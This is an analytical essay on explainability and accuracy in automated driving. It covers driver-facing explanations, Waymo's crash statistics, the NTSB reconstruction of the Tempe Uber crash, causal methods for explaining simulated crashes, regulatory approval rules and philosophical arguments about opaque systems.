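Participants in online experiments like these can usually answer when they are ready, and a mistake costs them at most a small bonus. A driver may have only seconds to act and has to watch the road while taking in the explanation. The online studies of the Concept-Wrapper Network also left out that pressure.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability in Automated Driving* that the value of an explanation depends on what the driver has already noticed. For example, when a car slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross, an explanation could be essential to safety if the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, but it adds nothing and takes up attention if the driver is already watching them. The researchers propose tracking the driver's gaze and giving explanations mainly when the car has detected something the driver has missed.

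This would be better than explaining every action, if it works. A camera can record where someone is looking, but people sometimes look straight at a hazard without noticing it. The rule also can't help when the driver has seen a hazard that the car has missed, which is when the driver most needs to know that the car won't brake.

Some studies of drivers support explaining less often. Kim and colleagues (2023), cited by Rakotonirainy and colleagues, found that drivers prefer explanations only in critical conditions, because constant ones are distracting and tiring to process. People also stop needing an explanation for behaviour they have seen many times, but need one again when something new happens.

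A display can report what the car has detected, such as "cyclist ahead", or what the detection means for the car's behaviour, such as "slowing to let the cyclist merge". According to Rakotonirainy and colleagues, Avetisyan and colleagues (2025) found that the second kind of explanation produced the highest trust in the situation but required more mental work. Higher trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. In the cyclist test on Motional's track, trusting the planner less made the safety driver safer.

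Drivers need a different explanation when the car reacts to an unfamiliar object. A car can brake for a mattress on a motorway without identifying it, because it only has to calculate that something is in its path. A driver who sees the mattress but can't make sense of the car's reaction needs to know what the object is and why the car responded to it. Rakotonirainy and colleagues suggest that the car could detect such situations by comparing what it has recognised with what is normally found on that kind of road. This resembles the warning about unusual apartments, the only addition that reliably helped people in those experiments. It may not work as well on a motorway, where the driver has less time to think about the warning.

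A review of 59 studies, by some of the same researchers, found that developers usually write explanations themselves, with little involvement from users. To learn what people would say, the team recorded 37 experienced drivers, including driving instructors, as they talked through real drives. Early results suggest that experts explain different driving situations in different ways. The team is turning these patterns into templates, which it plans to test on passengers in automated vehicles.

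None of these findings shows how explanations affect takeover time, the time a driver needs to regain control. An explanation could shorten it by directing the driver's eyes to the hazard, or lengthen it by drawing them to a screen. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving some drivers a plain alert and others an alert with a reason before the same hazard. They would need to record when each driver looked at the hazard, when the driver took control, and whether the driver avoided a collision, rather than rely on ratings of trust or preference.

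### Before, during and after an event

An explanation can prevent a crash only if it arrives while someone can still act on it, so explanations given before an event have the best chance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a message about roadworks 500 metres ahead gives the driver 18 seconds to look up, understand the problem and take the wheel. But the car has to predict the problem to explain it in advance, so it can't warn the driver about a cyclist it has failed to detect. A display that continuously shows the planner's concepts can still help, as it did in the cyclist test.

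There is much less time during an event. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, roughly the time someone might take to read a short sentence. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver would finish reading almost at the moment of impact. A single spoken word or a light on the correct side of the windscreen might be quick enough to help, but it would be closer to an alarm than an explanation. Making a driving model write its reasons faster wouldn't solve this, because most of the delay comes from the driver reading them.

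An explanation given after a crash may help prevent later ones. An engineer can use it to find a fault that affects a whole fleet, and a driver who learns why the car braked may know when to watch the car more closely. There is also time to check whether the explanation is faithful. Without that check, a plausible but false explanation could lead the engineer to repair the wrong component.

When a car has no driver, explanations given before or during an event can help only if a remote operator receives them and can act in time. Most of the safety benefit would therefore have to come from engineers who study the system before release or after an incident.

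### What people say they want

People may want explanations even when these don't improve decisions, and some researchers have asked them how much accuracy they would give up to get them. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard evidence and discussed it before giving their views. The jurors weighed more accurate systems that couldn't explain their decisions against less accurate ones that could. They favoured accuracy in health care but considered explanations at least as important in other settings.

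Nussberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed people about AI in *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable in a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions.

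Both studies suggest that many people would choose the more accurate system where an error could kill someone. This finding may not apply to driving, because people answering such a question have to accept that a trade-off exists. Their choice doesn't establish that explainable cars are less safe, and they might choose differently if engineers could use the explanations to fix faults.

The answers also depend on what people think an explanation is. Most would probably assume that it is true, and might value it less if they knew that a driving model's explanation can differ from the actual cause of its action. They might also change their answers if they learned that explanations can make people accept more errors.

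How much people like explanations is also a poor guide to whether the explanations help them. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert-written explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. For the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. People who saw explanations weren't significantly more accurate on either task. Marusich and colleagues cite a similar result from Martens and colleagues (2025), whose participants found written stories about a model's decision more convincing than the technical explanation alone in at least 90% of cases. The stories improved participants' understanding of the model but didn't affect whether they agreed with it.

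People's preferences still matter when a company or government chooses between explainability and accuracy, because the choice affects the public. But it also matters whose preferences are counted, since a passenger might accept a slightly higher risk in return for knowing why the car brakes, while a pedestrian would share that risk without seeing the explanation.

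## Road records, crash investigations and approval rules

A pedestrian who never sees a car's explanations may care only about how often such cars hit people. If a fleet has driven far enough and injured few people, its record might be reason enough to allow it on the road, even if nobody can explain its decisions. The rarer the harm, the farther the fleet must drive to establish that record, and deaths are very rare per mile driven.

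### How many miles without a death?

In *Driving to safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars must travel without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads and drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

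Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then 0.0000000109, and the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − 0.0000000109)^n. That chance shrinks as n grows. Once it falls to 5%, a record with no deaths would be surprisingly lucky for cars that were no safer than people. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

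A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. By the same reasoning, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles if one person died along the way, and about 578 million if two did.

It takes even longer to show that the cars are safer than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's estimate as 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. The paper criticizes RAND's use of a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but this matters little with 44 deaths. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

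Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can assess its injury rate sooner. RAND puts the American rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a company could show that its cars match that rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### What a software update does to the count

These calculations assume that the cars are equally safe over all n miles, which may not be true if the software changes. Strictly, the count should restart after every update. A company driving 5 million miles a week would then have to leave its software unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, even if it found a dangerous fault in the second week.

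Companies therefore combine miles from different versions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, does this in most of its safety research. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying emergency braking routinely combine data from different manufacturers' systems.

Combining data from different software versions is reasonable for judging a fleet's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. An update doubles the rate to 1.2, and the fleet drives another 10 million miles. The combined rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. An analyst who looked at the new version separately would have a strong warning, because it would have about 12 injury crashes where the old version would have had 6. A doubling of the death rate would take far longer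 to notice because deaths are much rarer than injury crashes.

Miles driven before a software update can be more useful if engineers understand what the update changed. If they change only the rule for choosing a parking space, they have good reason to think the car's record of braking for pedestrians still applies. After retraining an end-to-end driving model, they need new tests because any part of its behaviour might have changed. An interpretable planner may therefore need fewer new miles after an update, although nobody has measured how many fewer.

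### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. The 95% intervals are calculated from the approximate number of Waymo crashes and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
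|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance, but not for an unfair human baseline. Waymo takes the human crash rates from police records of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

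The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims covering 25 million miles and found that Waymo's vehicles had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

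Early results were much less certain. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million driverless miles. That figure is based on only about three crashes, and the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2, so the higher rate in the table doesn't show that the cars got worse.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. Its summary of that paper gives reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. They have held up over nearly five times the distance, which is encouraging. Waymo did the analysis itself, but American regulators require it to report these crashes, and it publishes the data so that other researchers can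 check the results.

The total distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanged software. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence, but their results depend on how realistically the simulated cars and people behave.

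This record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same places. It is much weaker evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in those cities, or on motorways. Crash counts also miss some kinds of harm. If a car blocks an ambulance without touching it, the patient may die from the delay, but no crash has occurred, so engineers would have to look for that fault in some other way.

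### Why not compare one company with another?

Comparing crash counts between a company with a planner that people can follow and one with a black box would not isolate the effect of explainability. The companies would also differ in their sensors, maps, remote operators, speeds and cities, and any of these could affect the number of crashes.

The choice of city alone can reverse a ranking of companies by crash rate. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Suppose one company has a rate of 2.0 in San Francisco and another has a rate of 1.5 in Phoenix. The second company's rate is lower, but it is 23% below that of local drivers, while the first company's is 70% below.

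A company that invests in explainability may also test more carefully, so adjusting for location wouldn't be enough to isolate the effect of explainability. Too few companies operate large driverless fleets to separate these influences statistically.

A fairer experiment would randomly assign one of two planners to each car in a fleet of identical cars. If the injury rate was close to Waymo's 0.67 per million miles, each planner would need about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Together, the two planners would need nearly four times Waymo's entire driverless mileage. Road records can show that a particular system is safe, but they can't yet show whether making it explainable would increase or reduce deaths.

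### What investigators reconstructed in Tempe

Records of individual decisions can reveal a fault that crash counts miss. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

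Uber's system had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. It recorded the output of each stage, so investigators could reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path | Continued at 44 miles an hour |
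| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
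| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. The system failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it reclassified her repeatedly. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

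The records also show why the car braked late. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, in case it was a false alarm or the human operator took over. The system didn't warn the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely reduce the impact speed.

Investigators can use these records to estimate how a different design would have performed. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at the system's normal limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 18, if the brakes had reached full force at once. The actual reduction would have been smaller because brakes take time to reach full force, but the system's delay in braking clearly made the crash worse.

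Uber changed the system to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At about 45 miles an hour, the car would then have been about 80 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres. This was Uber's own estimate, but the records made it possible to identify the faults and check whether the repairs addressed them.

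The fleet's earlier record had given little warning. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents while its cars were driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. Someone who read only those figures might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

Investigators could find several faults worth fixing without a model that was interpretable throughout. The records show that the system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle and how the later stages responded, though not why it made the mistake. Such records are useful only if a company looks for dangerous behaviour in them. Engineers could have found the same faults before the crash by reading the design and testing it with someone crossing mid-block.

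The software was also only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A complete explanation of the car's decisions would have included none of these factors.

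### Finding the cause when the controller is a black box

A more fully learned system may have no record of how it classified an object or where it expected the object to go. Investigators would have the sensor data and the car's movements, but no readable account of how the system got from one to the other. Researchers at King's College London have developed a way to investigate such crashes by rerunning the system in altered scenes.

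In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car to test a method of explaining crashes. The car has a neural network that steers around obstacles using laser scans. The method looks for the smallest group of obstacles that is enough to reproduce a crash when all the others are removed. For example, if the car crashes on a track with 15 obstacles, and crashes in the same place when only three of them remain, those three are the explanation.

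Two conditions prevent misleading answers. An explanation can include only obstacles that the car had detected before the crash, and the new crash must be of the same kind as the original, which in the experiments meant hitting the same obstacle. Without the second condition, removing one obstacle might cause the car to hit a different one, and the researchers would be explaining the wrong crash.

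Trying every combination soon takes too long, because each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations. The researchers therefore start with a rough ranking:

1. They remove random groups of obstacles and run the simulation each time.
2. They give each obstacle a degree of responsibility. An obstacle whose removal prevents the crash on its own scores 1. If the crash stops only when two obstacles are removed together, each scores ½.
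3. They start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
4. They try smaller combinations of those obstacles to see whether fewer are enough.

The method was tested on 32 simulated crashes. The table gives the median number of simulations needed to find the smallest explanation, with 200 random removals in the first step.

| Obstacles on the track | Trying every combination | Guided search |
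|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search was slower with few obstacles and about three times as fast with 12 or 15. *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports the team's claim that the search can reduce computing effort by orders of magnitude. The results support this only for a version that skips the last step, and only if the 200 preparatory runs are excluded. Not counting those runs, that version needed 7 simulations instead of 1,152 on the most crowded tracks, but its typical explanation contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

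Removing an obstacle is a crude test, because a small change in its position might also have prevented the crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore move obstacles as well. The smaller the movement needed to change the outcome, the higher the obstacle's score. They tested this method on a wider range of tracks in two driving simulators, and it generally needed fewer simulations to find explanations than the earlier ranking.

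One of their examples shows that "the cause" of a crash can mean different things. Removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so the earlier method gave all five a responsibility of 1. But only three were needed to reproduce it. The other two each affected the car's route in the full scene, but the car would still have crashed if both had been absent. The new method gave the three obstacles scores of 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, and the other two 0.36 and 0.38.

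A court might care most about whether the crash would have happened without a particular obstacle, which is true of none of the five. An engineer who wants a simple test case would prefer the group of three. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that looking for obstacles whose removal prevents a failure might suit crash investigations better, and they plan to study this next.

Anyone with the simulator can check these explanations by running the same controller again, which is an advantage over a sentence that a driving model writes about itself. Like other post-hoc explanations, they don't reduce accuracy, but they require computing time and a simulator good enough to reproduce the crash. Both studies used fixed obstacles and assumed that nothing else would vary between runs. On a real road, a pedestrian might walk differently if the car slowed down, and investigators would have to guess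 how.

The method also shows what mattered in the scene but not what was wrong with the controller. In Tempe, it would probably have shown that the woman with the bicycle mattered, which everyone already knew. Investigators could learn more by changing other details, for example by removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk. Even then, they might discover that the car brakes for pedestrians at crosswalks without finding out that it had discarded her past positions. An investigator would ideally have both readable records and repeated simulations, since they provide different information.

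### What approval rules require

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a system before it has a long record on the road. In 2022, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems that regulators can't fully inspect or test in a laboratory.

According to Eriksson, the regulation limits each system to specified conditions, such as certain roads or weather. Regulators then test the whole system's behaviour in a range of scenarios, without examining how each component works. They also rely on road tests and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Either a rule-based planner or a neural network can gain approval this way if it behaves safely in the tests.

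Eriksson concludes that this process never resolves the uncertainty about how the vehicles will behave, and that it makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. That seems accurate, since no set of scenarios can include everything that happens on a road. Explaining the planner wouldn't remove the uncertainty either, because an engineer could understand every rule in it and still not anticipate how other drivers will react. The strength of the European approach depends on how quickly regulators notice problems after approval and whether they act on them.

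Recording rules could help them do this, but they require much less detail than investigators had in Tempe. EU law requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires a record of, among other things, when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. For the Tempe crash, a record like this would have shown that the system was driving and when the operator intervened, but not that the system had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian.

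Regulators could require more detailed crash records without requiring the planner to be interpretable. A car with separate stages could save the objects it detected and the paths it predicted in the 30 seconds before a crash. A car with an end-to-end model could save its sensor data and exact software version so that investigators could rerun the model. Neither requirement would reduce accuracy, though both would use storage and might raise privacy concerns.

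### Safety cases

The UN's broader rules for automated driving systems also rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases a system, and says the document describes the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. Crash records after release provide a check on whether the argument was right.

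A company that claims its car gives way to emergency vehicles might divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the car detects a siren or flashing lights, does so from every direction, and then moves aside safely. It would need evidence for each. Average driving scores wouldn't be enough, because emergency vehicles are rare.

Interpretability can strengthen such an argument or expose a gap in it. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard's finding that the rear camera was unused would undermine the claim that the car detects emergency vehicles from every direction, even if no test had included one approaching from behind. A team with a black box could support the claim by running many tests with ambulances in different positions, but it might not think to run them.

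UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address but does not prescribe a technology or a passing score. Companies can therefore use whichever model works best, but much depends on the people who review the case, because a long, well-organised argument can still rest on weak evidence.

A safety case explains why people believe a system is safe, but not why the car braked on a particular occasion. Neither the European approval rules nor UL 4600 requires a reason for each decision.

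### Who is entitled to an explanation?

Most of the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply directly to cars. Providers of high-risk AI systems generally have to make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output. As adopted in 2024, however, the Act leaves vehicles to existing approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing future rules under those laws. The Act's separate right to an explanation covers decisions based on certain listed uses of AI, such as credit scoring, so it may apply to someone refused a loan but doesn't apply to a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car.

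The pedestrian could still go to court. Approval depends on how a type of vehicle behaves in general, but a court has to decide who was responsible for one crash, so the reason for a single decision may matter a great deal. If the manufacturer has the only usable records, the injured person may be unable to challenge its account. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that European lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected criminal liability for serious harm.

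Independent investigators could reduce that imbalance if they had access to the data. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, warns that Europe's arrangements for transparency and investigation haven't kept up with the newest driver assistance systems. Under UN Regulation 171, these systems can steer, brake and overtake without direct input from the driver, who remains responsible.

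The United States has relied more on reporting crashes than on approving systems in advance. The NTSB found in 2019 that federal guidance gave regulators no way to evaluate an automated driving system. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter. Federal rules now require companies to report crashes, so researchers can check Waymo's figures. But a crash report generally describes what happened, and the fault that caused the crash may remain unknown.

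Aviation and medicine also combine testing with records and monitoring, but with different priorities. Aviation software standards require engineers to trace code to a written requirement and to tests, which is difficult for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Investigators can use flight recorders to reconstruct an accident in detail. American regulators assess medical devices mainly on evidence that they are safe and effective for a stated use, so a device can be approved even if nobody fully understands how it reaches its answers. They can also approve a plan for software changes in advance, including how the manufacturer will test each one. A similar plan for cars would let companies correct faults without restarting the approval process, while making clear which earlier evidence still applied.

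## Choosing when accuracy and explanation do conflict

Some philosophers think regulators are right to approve a medical device that nobody fully understands, provided it is accurate enough. Others think people need explanations even if providing them makes a system somewhat less accurate. The dispute matters in practice only when the most accurate system a company can build is one that people can't understand.

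### The robot surgeon

A well-known thought experiment asks a patient to choose between two surgeons. One is a person who can explain each step of the operation but loses more patients. The other is a robot that loses fewer, though nobody can explain how it decides where to cut. The argument for accuracy runs as follows:

1. A patient should choose the surgeon who offers the best chance of survival.
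2. The robot offers the better chance, and nobody can explain its decisions.
3. The patient should therefore choose the robot, and a rule against unexplained decisions would cost lives.

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin reply that anyone who poses the question this way assumes the trade-off that the question is meant to show. The example omits a third surgeon, a robot that is just as skilful but that people can understand, and gives no reason to think such a robot is impossible.

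Their reply is useful to engineers but doesn't help the patient, for whom the robot is still the better choice if only the two surgeons are available. The example supports using an opaque system that has proved safer than the existing alternatives, but not making the next system a black box without first trying to build an interpretable one.

A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human-driven one faces much the same choice as the patient, if the driverless taxi's record is long enough to establish that it injures fewer people. The passenger is also choosing for pedestrians, who have no say. The comparison fits a supervised car less well, because the robot's death rate applies to the robot working without supervision.

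### London's argument from existing medicine

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion from what doctors already do:

- Doctors know little about the causes of many diseases or how many treatments work.
- They are still right to use a treatment if rigorous tests show that it helps. According to *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, London's examples are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium, which still has no agreed explanation.
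- A causal theory can be less reliable than a test. Some therapies rested on theories that later proved wrong, as *The Deception of Certainty* notes in its summary of London's argument.
- A less accurate diagnostic model leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for unnecessary tests.

London concludes that developers shouldn't put explainability ahead of accuracy in fields where people don't know the underlying causes. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where the science is more complete. Driving resembles both fields. Engineers can calculate how far a car needs to stop on a wet road, so they have little excuse for a planner whose following distance can't be explained. London's argument is stronger for predicting when a pedestrian will step off the kerb, because nobody has a comparable theory of that.

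*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that doctors rely on MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But the designers of an MRI scanner can explain how it works, whereas nobody at a car company can explain how a large neural network works.

Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems but require them to agree with expert knowledge as well as do well in tests, as Buijsman (2026) describes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test, but it would fail this requirement because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Applying the requirement to a self-driving car brings back some of the demand for explanations, because engineers can't tell whether the car's planner brakes for pedestrians or for their shadows without finding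 out what it responds to.

### Hidden faults and changed conditions

London's argument also depends on tests that predict how a system will perform in use. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell the case of a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow. Its test score was excellent because the wolves in the pictures stood in snow. Anyone who relied on that score would have wrongly expected the model to recognize a wolf in a summer forest.

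Cars can have faults of this kind. Buijsman mentions a 2021 report that Tesla's driving software had mistaken the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. People can work out the cause of this mistake without seeing inside the software, because the moon has roughly the right shape and colour. Buijsman accepts that people can sometimes diagnose a black box this way, but expects most faults to be subtler.

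Yoon and colleagues also cite an American healthcare algorithm that was biased against Black patients. Researchers uncovered the bias from detailed records without seeing inside the algorithm, though Yoon and colleagues think seeing inside would have made the work much easier. Fazelpour explains that the bias arose because the developers used spending on a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. An interpretable model trained to predict spending would have had the same bias, and a test that scored predictions of spending would have missed it. Similarly, if engineers train and score a planner by how closely it matches human drivers, it can score well by speeding when the drivers do. Somebody therefore has to question whether the target is the right one, whichever kind of model the team uses.

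A model's accuracy may not hold when conditions change. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the objection that drugs are often said to work much the same outside a trial, whereas a machine-learned model may do far worse at another hospital in the same city. Models, unlike drugs, also receive software updates. Fazelpour points out that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while lowering it in the cases where people had learned to rely on the model.

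London's supporters could answer that companies should test again after every update and in every new city. For a driverless car, this is reasonable for common errors but not for deaths, which are too rare to measure again each time. In a supervised car, the driver's expectations come partly from the version before the update, and an explanation might show the driver that the car now behaves differently. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only its answers kept relying on it after its accuracy fell, and explanations seemed to reduce this problem.

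These objections raise the standard of evidence, but they don't refute London's claim that good evidence of results can justify using something nobody understands. When harms are rare and roads change, a company may be unable to meet that higher standard by testing alone.

### What companies owe to people who are hurt

People might also be entitled to explanations, even if those explanations prevent no injuries. In one version of this argument, which Buijsman attributes to Vredenburgh (2022), someone affected by an important decision has a right to pursue their interests and to hold the decision-maker to account. To dispute the reasoning behind a decision, rather than the facts, a person has to know that reasoning. A black box doesn't provide it, so using one wrongs the person even if its decisions are usually correct.

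This argument works well for a loan applicant, who can correct an error or apply again with a better case. A pedestrian doesn't apply to the car for anything and can't prepare for its decision, so only the right to hold someone to account remains. Detailed crash records and reruns of the software might satisfy that right. General information about the car's goals and error rates would not be enough because, as Buijsman says, such information lets people object to a system as a whole but not to a particular decision.

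In a supervised car, explanations can also shift blame onto the driver. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a doctor sends home a patient who needed a ventilator. A doctor who understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway seems more responsible than one who couldn't have known. Similarly, a manufacturer could argue that a low dashboard score for "close to cyclist" was a warning, even if the driver had only two seconds to notice it. American law already gives developers an incentive to provide explanations. According to Yoon and colleagues, it exempts much medical decision software from the testing required of devices if professionals can review the basis for each recommendation. An explanation should count as a warning only if the driver could realistically have used it in time.

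### Weighing one kind of error against another

Philosophers of science use the argument from inductive risk to think about such choices in general. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz trace it to a point about statistical tests. Nobody can be certain that a hypothesis is true, so anyone deciding whether to accept one should consider how much harm would result from wrongly accepting it and from wrongly rejecting it.

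Suppose that in a million decisions an opaque planner misses 14 real hazards and makes 100 needless stops, while an interpretable planner misses 10 hazards and makes 400 needless stops. The opaque planner is more accurate, with 114 errors against 410. But if a missed hazard is as bad as *w* needless stops, the total harm is 14*w* + 100 for the opaque planner and 10*w* + 400 for the interpretable one, so the interpretable planner does less harm when *w* is above 75. On a quiet street, where a needless stop delays a few people, a missed pedestrian is surely more than 75 times as bad, which favours the interpretable planner. On a busy motorway, where a needless stop could cause a pile-up, the opaque planner might be safer.

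Many philosophers apply the same reasoning to the choice between accuracy and interpretability. A less accurate model makes more errors, but an opaque model's errors may more often go unnoticed, and which is worse depends on the setting. Fazelpour cites Babic and colleagues (2021), who would put accuracy first in diagnosis but might give up some of it when deciding who receives a scarce treatment, because a fair procedure matters more there.

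The severity of a possible error is not enough to decide between accuracy and explanation. The European Commission's expert group on AI, quoted in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, treats severe consequences as a reason to demand more explanation, but severe consequences are equally a reason to demand more accuracy.

Grote and Buchholz argue that some of these choices need no moral judgement. In their view, a real trade-off exists only if nobody can have both accuracy and explainability and neither option is clearly better. An interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box removes the conflict. In other cases, the purpose makes one quality clearly more important. For example, biologists who use AlphaFold to predict protein structures want the most accurate prediction because they can check it by experiment. Putting accuracy first for this reason is harder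 to justify in driving, because a car acts on its planner's choice immediately. The car would need another check that catches bad choices before anyone is hurt.

### Development effort and risk

How much accuracy a team gives up also depends on how much time it has to develop the system. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, propose adding development time to the trade-off alongside performance and explainability. They argue that on some tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time can improve one only by giving up some of the other, but with more time it may be able to improve both.

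They also think Rudin's comparison is unfair to black boxes. She considers what skilled people can achieve by refining an interpretable model for months, but not what they could learn by studying a black box for just as long. This complaint is reasonable, and the faults that Motzkus and Bernhard found inside finished driving models support it.

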